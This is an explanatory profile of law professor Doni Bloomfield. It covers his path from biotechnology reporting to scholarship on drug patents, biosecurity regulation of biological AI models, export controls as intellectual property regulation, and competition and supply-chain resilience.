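# Doni Bloomfield: from biotechnology reporting and law to biosecurity scholarship at Fordham

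## Who is Doni Bloomfield, and how did he move from reporting to law?

Doni Bloomfield is an associate professor at Fordham Law School in New York. He works on intellectual property, antitrust, health law and biosecurity, including how governments should handle the biological risks of artificial intelligence. He came to biosecurity through the drug industry, which he covered as a reporter for Bloomberg News and later studied as a researcher on drug patents.

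A few terms recur in his work. Biosecurity means preventing deliberate or accidental harm from pathogens, toxins and other biological agents. Knowledge or a tool is dual-use if it can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. A biological AI model, as distinct from a general chatbot, is trained on biological data such as genetic or protein sequences. Export controls are laws that restrict sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or persons.

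Scientists already use AI to predict the structures of proteins and to write new bacterial genomes, and someone with bad intentions might use the same models. The Greenwall Foundation is funding Bloomfield to work on this problem through its *Faculty Scholars Program*, which supports research in bioethics. His project is to survey what the models can do, examine how past attempts to control dual-use information turned out, and propose a framework for regulating AI models that leaves room for science and liberty. A lawyer is most useful for the last part, because a rule that keeps a dangerous method from a terrorist can also keep it from a vaccine researcher, and a rule about information can conflict with free speech. The foundation lists the danger that information regulations pose to civil liberties among his interests, so he is not simply an advocate of tighter control.

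### Chicago and Bloomberg News

Bloomfield earned a bachelor's degree in economic history at the University of Chicago and then covered biotechnology for Bloomberg News in Boston, according to his Fordham Law School faculty page, *Doni Bloomfield*. His author biography at Lawfare, a law and national security publication, is also titled *Doni Bloomfield* and likewise puts the reporting before law school. Neither page dates the job, but a magazine byline suggests he held it in or around May 2017.

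The article was a *Bloomberg Businessweek* cover story about Alexion, a biotechnology company in New Haven, and its drug Soliris. *How do you maximize the profits of a drug* (Elgin, Bloomfield and Chen, 2017) opens in September 2015, when a kidney specialist in Oklahoma City took a startling call while she and her colleagues were treating a new mother whose health was failing. It then turns to the company's sales methods.

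Soliris works for many people with two rare and often fatal blood disorders. It took 15 years and $850 million to bring to market. Leaf and Entis (2017), in *Brainstorm Health Daily*, a *Fortune* newsletter, summarised the article at length and highlighted the role of law. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 offers financial incentives, including a longer period without direct competition, to companies that develop medicines for uncommon diseases. Congress wanted to encourage drugs that the market would otherwise neglect, and companies developed them. Orphan drugs made up 41 percent of all medicines that reached the market in 2014.

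Soliris could also cost as much as $700,000 a year, and it brought in most of Alexion's $3 billion in sales in 2016. At the top price, treating about 1,200 patients for one year would bring in as much as the drug had cost to develop, and treating about 4,300 would match the company's entire annual sales. Each additional patient was worth a great deal, and there were few to find. The reporters described salespeople who reportedly bullied doctors into prescribing Soliris even when it was unclear whether the drug would help. Leaf and Entis treat these practices as allegations and add that Alexion had by then replaced most of the managers responsible and appointed a head of culture.

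Soliris was an extreme case of a wider pattern. In 2016, the average American patient on an orphan drug took one that cost $136,000, up 38 percent since 2010. One estimate projected that worldwide sales of such drugs would roughly double to $209 billion by 2022.

Three reporters share the byline, so the article is weak evidence of what Bloomfield thought. But he had worked on a story about a legal monopoly, its benefits and the behaviour it encouraged before he wrote about such monopolies as a scholar. His biographies at Fordham, Greenwall and Lawfare don't explain why he changed careers.

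### Yale and two federal clerkships

Bloomfield earned his law degree at Yale and clerked for Judge Timothy Dyk of the Federal Circuit and Judge Patricia Millett of the D.C. Circuit. He also held a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard Medical School. The fellowship seems to have come before his research post at Johns Hopkins, because *Around the Law School*, a Fordham Law School newsletter that introduced him to alumni in 2025, works backwards from Johns Hopkins to Harvard and then to Bloomberg News. The newsletter omits the clerkships and the faculty page lists them without dates, so it is unclear whether he clerked before the fellowship, after it, or both. His published biography lists no law-firm practice.

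A clerk on a federal court of appeals is usually a recent law graduate who works for one judge for about a year. These courts hear no witnesses. Normally, three judges review the record from a trial court or agency, read the written arguments, question the lawyers, and decide whether the earlier decision contained a legal error that matters. The clerk goes through the same material first, checks the precedents, and often writes the judge a memorandum on how the case might come out. Afterwards, the clerk may draft parts of the opinion, which the judge can rewrite or discard. Only the judge votes, so readers can't infer Bloomfield's views from the decisions of Dyk or Millett. A clerk does learn in detail how a judge sees certain kinds of disputes.

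Disputes at the Federal Circuit are very often about patents. Congress set the court up in 1982 and gave it nearly all patent appeals in the country, whether they start in a trial court or at the Patent Office. One such appeal concerned CRISPR, a method of editing genes. In February 2017 a Patent Office tribunal ruled in favour of the Broad Institute in Massachusetts and against the University of California. The ruling was excellent news for Editas, a company that depended on the Broad's patents. BioWorld, a trade news service, reported an analyst's view that the university could settle, seek a second proceeding on a new set of claims, or appeal directly to the Federal Circuit, which would take about 18 months. The university appealed, and in September 2018 the court upheld the ruling. Bloomfield has no known connection with the case, but it is the kind of dispute that a biotechnology reporter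 might cover and a Federal Circuit clerk might work on.

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, hears a large share of the challenges to federal agencies. Its judges spend much of their time on whether Congress gave an agency the power it claims and whether the agency gave adequate reasons for using it. Anyone who wants a federal agency to test AI models, or to decide who may see dangerous biological data, has to expect a lawsuit over these questions. Export controls are a partial exception, since Congress has exempted most decisions under the main export-control statute from the ordinary law on judicial review. That makes them a biosecurity tool that is quick to impose and hard to contest.

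Before she became a judge, Millett spent four years on the appellate staff of the Justice Department's Civil Division, according to *Patricia A. Millett*, her official D.C. Circuit biography. She also spent eleven years in the Office of the Solicitor General, which represents the federal government before the Supreme Court. She then led the Supreme Court and appellate practices of a private firm, and joined the D.C. Circuit in December 2013.

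### Drug patents at Harvard

Bloomfield's fellowship was at the Program on Regulation, Therapeutics, and Law, a Harvard Medical School group that studies how law affects the price, safety and supply of medicines. Fordham Law School lists seven papers that he wrote with Aaron Kesselheim, the physician and lawyer who leads the group. They appeared between 2021 and 2024, five of them in 2022. Most are about how a company's monopoly on a drug can last much longer than the patent on the drug itself.

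A patent lasts about 20 years from the date of application. In exchange for publishing an invention, its owner may stop others from making, using or selling it. When the patents on a medicine expire, other companies can sell generics, which are copies with the same active ingredient, and the price usually falls. But a company can keep patenting changes related to the original molecule, such as a new dosage, a different delivery mechanism or a better manufacturing step. Critics call this evergreening, and they call a dense cluster of such patents a thicket. Fortune (2020) reported that Michael Bloomberg, the founder of the company that owns Bloomberg News and then a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, proposed allowing only one patent for each new brand-name drug. The proposal is simple, but it would also remove the patent reward for later improvements that help patients,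 so its merits depend largely on what the follow-on patents cover.

**Patents on safety programmes.** Some medicines are too dangerous to sell on an ordinary prescription. Thalidomide, which doctors now use to treat a bone marrow cancer, causes severe birth defects if a woman takes it while pregnant. Since 2007 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit power to make the seller of such a drug run a safety programme. The programme may require doctors to certify that they understand the risk, pharmacies to enrol, and patients to take regular tests. Companies have patented parts of these programmes. Bloomfield, Bryan Walsh and Kesselheim discussed the practice in *Extending Drug Monopolies by Patenting Safe Drug Use*, a 2022 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*.

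A brand-name drug company might hold a patent on checking each patient against a central database before a pharmacy ships its drug. The FDA will not approve a generic version without a comparable safety programme, so a generic company that follows the rule risks infringing the patent. If the brand-name company has also listed the patent in the Orange Book, the FDA's register of drug patents, a prompt lawsuit will ordinarily delay the generic's approval for up to 30 months, even if the patent later turns out to be worthless.

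Congress foresaw some of this. The FDA may let a generic company run a separate programme if a patent blocks a shared one and the company has tried to get a licence. The company must then design a different programme that is just as safe, which is awkward if the patented steps are the sensible ones.

The narcolepsy drug Xyrem shows how long the argument can go on. Its active ingredient is a form of GHB, a drug of abuse, so its maker, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, distributed it through a central pharmacy that kept a database of patients and prescribers. Jazz patented the arrangement, and generic companies challenged the patents. In 2018 the Federal Circuit agreed with the Patent Office that the challenged claims covered obvious ideas. Much of the evidence came from documents about the programme that the FDA had put online for a public meeting. A patent from the same family was still in the Orange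 Book in 2023, when the court ordered Jazz to remove it. The law provides for listing patents on a drug or a method of using it, but this one claimed a computer system.

The argument for patenting a programme is much weaker than it is for a molecule, because a company cannot sell the drug without a programme and would have to build one even without a patent. The companies still have some case, since a programme that works takes effort to design and patents exist to reward that sort of effort.

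Bloomfield and the same two co-authors published *A Court Decision on "Skinny Labeling"* in *JAMA* in 2021. A drug often has several approved uses, and the patents on them expire at different times. Federal law lets a generic company leave a patented use off its label and sell the drug for the others. Lawyers call the result a skinny label. Without this option, a patent on one late-discovered use could keep generics from patients who need the drug for something else.

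The best-known dispute of this kind concerned carvedilol, a heart drug that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Coreg. The patent on the compound expired in 2007, but GlaxoSmithKline still had a patent on using it to treat heart failure. Teva, a generic manufacturer, launched its version with a label that omitted heart failure. GlaxoSmithKline sued, arguing that Teva was still encouraging doctors to prescribe the generic for the patented use, and a jury awarded it about $235 million. The trial judge threw out the verdict, but a divided panel of the Federal Circuit restored it in August 2021. The majority found enough evidence of encouragement in the rest of Teva's label and in marketing material that presented the generic as equivalent to Coreg. The dissenting judge thought Congress had invited generic manufacturers to leave patented uses off their labels, as Teva had done.

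A label has only modest control over what happens at the pharmacy. Pharmacists routinely substitute a generic for the brand without asking what the patient has, so a generic with a skinny label will end up treating some people for the patented condition. Brand-name companies see this as free riding on the trials that established the new use, while generic companies blame state substitution laws and medical habit. If courts count ordinary statements of equivalence as encouragement, a generic company cannot know in advance whether its label is legally safe, and a possible bill of $235 million is a strong reason to wait until every patent has expired. The second half of the *JAMA* article's title, *Another Challenge for Less Expensive Drugs*, suggests that Bloomfield and his co-authors shared this worry.

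In both disputes, the original patent on the ingredient was no longer the obstacle, or was only one of several. Bloomfield addressed the same concern with Kesselheim, William Feldman and Reed Beall in a 2022 *Health Affairs* study of patents and other legal protections for asthma and lung-disease inhalers from 1986 to 2020. An inhaler combines a drug and a device, and a company can patent either, so an old drug in a new device may have new legal protection. A companion article in *Nature Biotechnology* covered nebulizers, machines that turn liquid medicine into a mist.

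Bloomfield also wrote about biologics, which include many newer medicines. These are large, complicated molecules that manufacturers grow in living cells. Nobody can copy one exactly, so the equivalent of a generic is a biosimilar, a version close enough to show no meaningful difference in safety or effect. Bloomfield, Kesselheim and two colleagues reviewed the clinical trials of biosimilars for cancer in *JAMA Oncology* in 2022. In 2024 he and Kesselheim compared how much biologic patents cover in the United States and the European Union, and what that means for competition. By the time that paper came out, he was also the lead author of an article in *Science* on AI and biosecurity, written with a largely different group of colleagues, several of them from Johns Hopkins.

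## How did work with Johns Hopkins researchers bring him to AI and biology?

Before joining Fordham in 2024, Bloomfield was a senior research associate at the Center for Health Security in the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health. The earliest article on AI and biology in Fordham Law School's list of his work appeared in *Science* in August 2024, and he listed both affiliations on it. In *Could AI Be Used to Make Bioweapons*, a 2026 interview with the university's news site, Fordham Now, he discussed the dangers of AI in biology but did not explain how he came to the subject. He seems to have worked on drug patents at Harvard before joining the centre, and then turned to AI.

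### The centre and his collaborators

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) works in five areas: global health security, emerging diseases and epidemics, medical and public health preparedness, deliberate biological threats, and the opportunities and risks of the life sciences. Its staff includes experts in law and social science as well as physicians and biologists, and they write for officials as much as for other researchers. The centre worked on AI policy well before the *Science* article, according to the publication list on its *AIxBio* page. Its director testified on AI in health care in November 2023, and its staff sent comments to federal agencies the following winter and spring.

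The centre's staff gave priority to two dangers. AI might make it much easier to bring back a dangerous virus that is extinct or survives only in laboratories. It might also help someone create a new pathogen that could start a pandemic in people or an equivalent outbreak in animals or plants.

Tom Inglesby directs the centre and Anita Cicero is his deputy. Jaspreet (Jassi) Pannu held posts at both the centre and Stanford's medical school in 2024. Pannu was an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins by the time of a joint interview with Bloomfield, *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026). Pannu, Cicero and Inglesby had already called for stronger oversight of risky research on pathogens, a problem that AI raised in a new form, in a 2022 *Science* article written with three other researchers.

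All three co-wrote each of the three papers on AI and biology in Fordham's list. The first-named author of a biomedical paper has usually done most of the work. Fordham credits Bloomfield as lead author of the 2024 *Science* article and of a 2026 article in the same journal on controlling biological data. He and Pannu contributed equally to the 2024 article, according to a note at its end, and his work on it was supported by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much research on catastrophic risks. Pannu led the third paper, published in *PLOS Computational Biology* in 2025, and Bloomfield was second author.

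### The 2024 case for testing models before release

Some gene therapies use a harmless virus to carry a gene into a patient's cells. In *AI and biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a model able to design such a virus might also help design a more harmful one that evades immunity from vaccines. They wanted governments to require evaluation of the most advanced biological AI models before release, and to impose safety measures where the results warranted them. They defined a biological model fairly broadly, as any model that can meaningfully manipulate large amounts of biological data, even if its developers trained it mainly on something else.

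They did not think the models of 2024 greatly increased the danger. Evo, a model trained on DNA sequences, could produce only a "blurry image" of a new bacterial genome. Researchers still had to make a design in the laboratory to test it, and they had little data on what makes one pathogen spread better than another. A model trained only on natural pathogens may also struggle to design anything very unlike them. But the authors expected these limits to weaken, since laboratories could already produce good data on pathogens and would soon produce more at lower cost.

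Part of that assessment is now out of date. In the 2026 interview, Bloomfield said that Stanford researchers had used a biological AI model in 2025 to design modified viruses that killed *E. coli* better than natural ones. The viruses are evidence of what the models can design, but they pose no direct threat to people because they infect only bacteria.

Developers of biological models had already made voluntary commitments, in a statement called *Responsible AI x Biodesign*, to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, run them before releasing a model, and buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. TIME counted 175 signatories by August 2024. Cicero and Inglesby had signed as supporters, but they and their co-authors argued that the commitments would fall short because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, most model developers are not experts in biosecurity, and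 there was no agreed standard for assessing the risk. They also pointed out that no government relies on scientists' promises alone for laboratory work on live Ebola virus.

The authors wanted regulators to start with two classes of models. The first was models trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large amounts of computing, for example more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The second was models trained with less computing on especially sensitive data that few people can get, such as new data linking the genes of viruses to their capacity for pandemic spread.

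The example computing threshold, 10²⁶ operations, was very high. ESM3, a leading protein model announced in June 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a hundredth of that figure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had set a reporting threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the example threshold. On its own, the 10²⁶ rule would probably have covered no specialised biological model then in existence. This fit the team's view that those models did not pose a substantial risk. The data rule would have applied to models sooner. The team also wanted regulators to have some freedom to change the definition, because a model that can run laboratory experiments by itself might need testing even if it was never trained on biological data.

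Under the proposal, a federal agency would have each covered model independently tested for its ability to make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease, or escape immunity and medical treatment. Testing this directly could mean making the pathogen, which might cause the accident the test is meant to prevent. The proposal therefore includes proxy tests. For instance, evaluators could test whether an AI-controlled laboratory could make a dangerous pathogen without human help by asking it to make a harmless one. They would set a threshold in advance, such as the share of steps the system completes by itself. Officials would start from a presumption in favour of openness, but could restrict access to a model that crossed the threshold.

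A proxy is useful only if success on the harmless task predicts success on the dangerous one. It is hard to confirm that link without doing some of the work the proxy is supposed to replace.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it operates. Academic developers usually publish them, and anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data. Evo's developers, who included three of the *Science* authors, had tried to prevent misuse by leaving viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, out of its training data. Within weeks of the weights' publication, other scientists had fine-tuned Evo on viruses that infect humans.

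Those viruses belonged to a benign family, and the work did no harm. But it showed a serious weakness in testing models before release, because someone else can cheaply add the missing ability after a model passes. The authors said that oversight would have to account for fine-tuning, and endorsed limits on access to models with serious unresolved risks. They also asked the government to develop good practice for sharing new data on dangerous traits of pathogens.

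By 2026 the data had become the main target for proposed regulation. Bloomfield told Fordham Now that regulating the models themselves would be difficult because building them is becoming cheap and widespread. In *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that March, Pannu said that controls on the models looked unworkable because academic biologists rely so heavily on sharing models openly.

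Some scientists argued that a design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it, so governments should concentrate on the companies that sell synthetic DNA. The authors supported mandatory screening of orders but did not think it was enough. No country required it by law at the time, and a new American rule covered only buyers with federal funding. Even a universal rule would not stop everyone, because a skilled person may be able to make a dangerous sequence without ordering it whole.

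The team also looked up where the researchers behind 59 publications on biological models worked. Of these publications, 58 percent had an author in the United States, 19 percent in the United Kingdom, and 14 percent each in China and Germany. Americans were involved in 18 of the 20 models that had used the most computing, so an American law would have reached much of the field in 2024. It would also have given developers a reason to work elsewhere. The team therefore wanted countries to harmonise their standards, but did not want the leading countries to wait until everyone agreed.

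### Whether to regulate before the danger is clear

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, deputy head of George Mason University's graduate programme in biodefense, thought regulation was premature. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* reported her remarks at an event where Cicero also spoke. She objected to the impression that AI makes it easy to produce biological weapons, which she called a very complicated task. In her view, regulation should wait until researchers understand what the models can do, because no one can assess the risk before then.

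Her view has some historical support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly tried to make and release biological weapons in the early 1990s, but failed because it lacked the expertise. Bloomfield accepts the general point, and said in 2026 that some states and several well-funded terrorist groups had failed too. Someone who uses a model to design a pathogen must still make it, keep it stable and get it to spread.

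Cicero answered that governments should listen to what developers expect from the next generation of models. She also said that automated laboratories, some run remotely, might test many designs by trial and error, reducing the expertise a person needs. She told *TIME* that, without proper oversight, biological risks from AI could arise within 20 years, perhaps much sooner. In the *Science* article, she, Bloomfield and the others admitted that nobody could say when dangerous capabilities would appear. They saw this uncertainty as a reason to start early, since the main ingredients might already exist.

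The two sides were closer than the exchange suggests. Ouagrham-Gormley wanted better knowledge of what the models can do, and pre-release evaluation is one way to get it. They disagreed about whether a government should have the power to hold back a model while that knowledge is still poor. Without that power, a government may discover a dangerous capability only after the weights are public and cannot be recalled. But if it has the power and the tests are bad, it will delay useful research without improving safety. The authors tried to limit such delays by covering very few models.

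Some later evidence favours acting early. Nathan Labenz, who hosts *The Cognitive Revolution*, cited a finding that Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, had publicised by March 2026. It was that leading general models could work out what had gone wrong in a laboratory experiment from a phone picture better than the average person with a PhD. Practical skill of that kind is a large part of what Aum Shinrikyo lacked. The finding does not show that a novice with a chatbot could complete the whole process, which has many more steps.

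### Choosing which capabilities to test

To test models, officials need to know what to look for. The centre had posted a preprint on this question in June 2024, and the *Science* article cited it. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues covered the question more fully in the 2025 *PLOS* paper, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. They found no published outside assessment of the biosecurity risks of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. The few existing studies had mostly tested chatbots, and each rested on different assumptions about which threats mattered.

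The paper started from the American government's existing policy on dual-use research, revised in 2024, which described the kinds of laboratory experiment that deserve extra review. For each category in the policy, the paper gave examples of what an AI model would have to do to produce the same result faster, more cheaply or without the experiment. Scientists had fully achieved and validated only one of these examples.

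They then had to choose between testing for capabilities and testing for particular pathogens, and they recommended testing for the ability to produce a dangerous trait in any organism. Many biosecurity rules depend on a list of named organisms, which is easy to follow and works well for deciding who may hold a sample or ship it abroad. But biologists can now move traits from one organism to another, and a model might design something that is on no list. A model could also pass every question about the listed pathogens and still be able to make an unlisted one more contagious.

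They narrowed the long list of remaining possible harms by scale, giving priority to capabilities that could help create something that spreads by itself and causes a pandemic in people, or a similar disaster in animals, plants or the environment. A toxin or a pathogen that does not pass between people can kill many, but it harms only those exposed to it. This priority matches the 2024 policy, which reserved its highest category for research on potential pandemic pathogens.

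The authors acknowledged that traditional biosafety gives more attention to smaller, more likely accidents. Their ranking also puts some real threats second. Anthrax, which Aum Shinrikyo used, does not normally spread from person to person, so a model that could have helped the cult might still pass the most urgent tests. The ranking makes sense if evaluators have little time and the worst outcomes are far worse than the rest, as Pannu and colleagues believed. A government more worried about the most likely attack might choose differently.

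This makes an evaluator's job much shorter. The evaluator checks a few general abilities, starting with those that could lead to a pandemic, rather than asking whether a model could contribute to any biological accident or crime. The test depends on the model, because a chatbot can answer questions but a model that reads and writes DNA needs a computational task. The developers of Evo 2, the successor to Evo, adapted an existing benchmark of how well models predict the effects of changes to proteins.

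The paper also called for developers to decide before testing what score would be too high and how they would respond. They could remove the worrying data and retrain the model, try to erase the dangerous knowledge, or open the model only to approved users. Existing company thresholds were of limited help. Anthropic's, as the paper interpreted it, depended on how much a model improved people's accuracy on questions about biological weapons compared with using Google alone, and the company had not disclosed the questions. Secrecy is reasonable because a good set of questions could be useful to an attacker, but it prevents outsiders from checking the test. The paper suggested a secure system through which companies could share their evaluations with each other and with governments.

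In January 2025, before the paper appeared, the Trump administration revoked the 2023 executive order and its reporting requirement for large models. The US AI Safety Institute, which the *Science* authors had wanted to help design the tests, still existed when the authors finished the paper. The European Union's AI Act exempted models used only for scientific research, which could include some that most concerned the authors.

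### What a lawyer could contribute

Several of the hardest problems in the two papers are legal. However, neither team recorded who drafted which passage, and Cicero, like Bloomfield, has a law degree.

The first is drafting a definition that a developer can apply before spending money on a model. A computing threshold is clear but goes out of date quickly, while a phrase like "especially sensitive biological data" will last longer but cause more arguments. The *Science* paper proposed letting an agency revise the definition within limits. Congress would have to grant that flexibility explicitly, because in June 2024 the Supreme Court ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

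Another problem is that a condition on federal grants binds only those who take the money, and companies such as Google DeepMind, which made the AlphaFold protein models, can do without it. The authors therefore asked for legislation that applies regardless of funding. They cited the Food and Drug Administration as a precedent because it requires ethical standards in the human trials that support a drug's approval, including trials that companies pay for themselves.

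Bloomfield knew the agency from his work on its safety programmes for dangerous drugs. The 2024 proposal would let officials put similar conditions on a dangerous model. He had found that companies could use the drug programmes' rules against competitors. The proposal could carry the same risk, which the *Science* paper does not discuss.

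## What does he teach and study at Fordham?

Bloomfield joined Fordham as an associate professor in 2024. The following spring, Fordham Law School introduced him to its alumni as a scholar of intellectual property, antitrust and health law. His faculty profile now also lists biosecurity, national security law and torts (civil wrongs such as negligence). He teaches in all six areas, though the profile gives no course titles. He is also a fellow of the Thurman Arnold Project, a centre for competition policy at Yale.

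Fordham Law School says Bloomfield studies the role of law in "encouraging technological progress while reducing risk". Much of his research concerns externalities, which are benefits or harms to people other than the one making the decision. Patents help inventors collect more of the value of a good invention, but not all of it, and an inventor may pay nothing if somebody else turns the invention into a weapon. A factory owner who keeps spare machines ready for an emergency helps many people who will never pay for them. Bloomfield's recent law-review articles are mostly about preventing the misuse of inventions and maintaining spare production capacity for emergencies.

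### Export controls and intellectual property

A patent applicant has to explain an invention well enough for others in the field to make it, and the Patent Office normally publishes the application after 18 months. Export controls restrict the spread of the same kind of knowledge. The State and Commerce Departments can limit transfers of thousands of categories of American technology, including both equipment and know-how. A company may need a licence to email a design to a factory abroad, or even to show it to a foreign employee in its American office. The government has fined an Irish firm for selling disk drives to China, on the theory that American know-how brought the sale under American law.

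Bloomfield's article on the subject, *Export Controls as Intellectual Property Regulation*, appeared in the *Iowa Law Review* in July 2026. It is almost certainly a later version of *Intellectual Antiproperty*, a draft dated January 2025. Both draw on the same history, and Fordham places both in volume 111 of the journal. Fordham lists the two titles separately, but it also lists another of his articles twice, once as forthcoming and once with its page number. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a Stanford law professor, reviewed the draft favourably in March 2025 for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend recent work.

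The older title sums up the idea well. Intellectual property lets inventors collect some of the benefit their knowledge brings to others, while "antiproperty" lets the government suppress knowledge because of the harm it might do.

The government can do this in two main ways. Export controls apply to trade secrets, which are valuable business information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. For patents, the government can use the Invention Secrecy Act. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies, and if an agency objects, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order may confine the invention to classified work or forbid any disclosure. It lasts a year, the government can renew it, and no patent issues while it is in force.

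Both methods depend on timing. Export controls generally don't apply to information that is already public, including published patents, so the government has to act while the knowledge is still secret or in a pending patent application.

These powers date from the world wars, when Congress let the government restrict trade, keep patent applications secret and censor much else. During the Cold War the government gave up the wider censorship and concentrated on industrial knowledge, where controls were less likely to interfere with ordinary speech. Export controls loosened under Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama. Enforcement jumped in Donald Trump's first term because of concern about China, and the Biden administration tightened the rules further.

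Bloomfield uses this history to correct two common views. For more than a century, export controls have dealt with some of the harm that inventive knowledge can cause, at least where national security is concerned. Some scholars had argued that intellectual property law promotes invention but ignores this harm, which is true only of patent law taken alone. Bloomfield also finds that intellectual property often strengthens the state in this field, whereas other scholars had argued that companies use it to weaken the state. A company that wants trade-secret protection has to identify its secrets and control who sees them, which produces records that an export-control official needs. A patent applicant gives the government a written description of the invention before most other people have seen it.

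Ouellette quotes Bloomfield as saying that these laws "in effect added a new, enduring clause to the traditional IP bargain". The inventor gets exclusive rights, and the government gets the power to restrict knowledge of the invention.

A patent secrecy order can be broader than an export control, which usually leaves a company free to share knowledge with Americans at home. Ouellette suggests that inventors may therefore keep sensitive ideas as trade secrets instead of applying for patents. The public then loses the disclosure even though no official has ordered secrecy. She also notes that companies increasingly use confidentiality agreements, partly to get around bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. The government may be able to control more information as companies treat more of it as confidential.

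The article is mainly an argument about how to understand the law. Bloomfield wants scholars of intellectual property to study export controls alongside patents and trade secrets, since all three affect who can use an invention. Ouellette raised harder questions about policy, asking whether a long tradition of suppressing knowledge for national security could justify suppressing it to prevent other harms, and whether confining the controls to industrial knowledge adequately protects free speech.

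Both questions are hard to answer in biology. A vaccine company may treat a method of altering a virus as industrial knowledge, while a university may treat it as ordinary science. Export controls can also do little about a model that a university has already posted online.

### Competition and the risk of shortages

Export controls can also create risks. China refines 90 percent of the world's rare earth metals, which go into cars, drones and medical scanners. It restricted exports in 2025 partly in response to American controls on advanced computer chips, as Bloomfield and Jeff Gordon, who teaches at Vanderbilt Law School, point out in *The Law and Economics of Resilience* (2026). The two have also written a working paper on the wider effects of modern export controls.

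They define resilience as a market's ability to keep meeting demand, without extreme price changes, when something goes wrong. They don't want resilience at any cost, because money spent on spare capacity could go to something else. But a shortage can spread far from where it starts. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, American affiliates of Japanese firms found almost no substitutes for missing parts, and their output fell nearly one for one with their imports. American manufacturing output as a whole fell by 1 percent.

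Companies have some reason to prepare for such events, but probably not enough. A chip factory that always delivers on time helps the phone makers it supplies, the people who buy their phones, and the firms that sell it equipment. It even helps other chip buyers, because its customers don't compete with them for other suppliers' chips. But it cannot charge everyone who benefits. A company that fails to prepare may also escape much of the cost. If supplies are short across the market, it can raise its prices, as seems to have happened in meatpacking early in the COVID-19 pandemic. If it is important enough, the government may rescue it.

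Bloomfield came to both problems through antitrust law because competition makes them less severe. Antitrust agencies generally assess mergers without considering how a disaster at the merged company would harm others. In *Competition and Risk*, Bloomfield (2024) called this harm overlooked and defined risk as the expected value of harm to third parties from a large, unexpected change in supply or demand. A one-in-ten chance of a shortage that costs other people $1 billion would count as a risk of $100 million.

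A merger can increase that risk by leaving customers with fewer suppliers. It can also make it easier for the remaining companies to coordinate, so that none of them prepares to win over customers when a rival is in trouble. And a merged company may find it easier to tie its products together, so that a customer that depends on it for one product comes to depend on it for several.

The 2017 NotPetya malware attack, which badly damaged the shipping company Maersk and other large firms, is good evidence for the first of these effects. Bloomfield and Gordon cite a study by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, who found that the attack also substantially harmed the firms' customers, mainly those with few alternative suppliers.

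Manufacturers can sometimes replace a lost supplier quickly. In 1997 a fire stopped production of a brake valve that Toyota bought from a single source. Toyota recruited 36 new manufacturers, including a maker of sewing machines, and after five days its Japanese operation was again producing 14,000 cars a day. A drug company cannot step in that quickly because it needs regulatory approval first.

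At Harvard, Bloomfield had studied how patents delay cheap generic drugs. Cheap generic injectable medicines already exist, but their makers have too little reason to pay for reliable factories. More than half of these medicines were on the American shortage list at some point between 2011 and 2019. Anaïs Galdin, an economist whose model Bloomfield and Gordon use, estimated that a penalty equal to half the average firm's expected profit would make shortages 35 percent less likely and raise prices modestly. But contract law forbids penalty clauses, so a buyer who wants reliability takes less legal risk by offering a bonus.

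Bloomfield thought the agencies could often use existing law to block a merger that increases risk by harming competition. If a merger increases risk in some other way, they could still consider that when deciding which mergers to investigate. He wanted them to concentrate on mergers that would create especially large firms, or firms that many other industries depend on, such as an electricity company or a bank.

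The effects of a company merging with its own supplier are harder to predict. The merged company may take better care of its supply, since it now bears more of the cost of a breakdown, but it may also cut off its competitors' supply. Almetals, an American company that finished a specialised metal for the car industry, depended on Wickeder, the only firm that could mass-produce what it needed. Wickeder bought one of Almetals' rivals, later merged with its own closest competitor, and then ended its agreement with Almetals and demanded increasingly harsh terms. In 2008 a federal judge found that this was likely to put Almetals out of business and interrupt supply to its customers, and ordered Wickeder to keep to the contract. Bloomfield and Gordon conclude that mergers between companies and their suppliers are most likely to help in very competitive industries, but admit that nobody yet has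 good estimates of the effects a regulator would need to compare.

### Whether companies might prepare too much

Some economists think the market could produce too much resilience. Suppose ten companies each build a spare warehouse, hoping to be the only one with stock in a crisis. Much of what each hopes to earn is business taken from the other nine, so together they may spend more than the extra security is worth to society. In a theoretical model by Gene Grossman and colleagues, this effect outweighs, in many settings, the tendency to prepare too little.

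Bloomfield and Gordon doubt that this happens often. They argue that preparation also benefits other companies, and that price-gouging laws and fear for their reputations limit what companies can charge in a crisis. Companies also have less business to take if the government is likely to rescue their rivals. The result depends on the market, too. Earlier work on business stealing found that too many companies enter a market when their products are identical, but not when customers value variety, and many of the most important industrial inputs are imperfect substitutes for one another.

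They argue partly by analogy with innovation, where the evidence is better. One study of COVID-19 vaccines found that companies invested substantially less than would have been best for society. The analogy is reasonable, but the answer about price gouging weakens their claim that companies neglect preparation partly because they can raise prices when supplies run short. If law and reputation prevent large price rises, companies have less reason to overprepare, but being unprepared also costs them more.

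An insurer only has to cover its customer's losses, and most of the harm falls on other people, so charging careless companies more for insurance is not the simpler remedy it might seem. Insurers are also reluctant to cover pandemics and large cyberattacks, because thousands of customers could claim at once.

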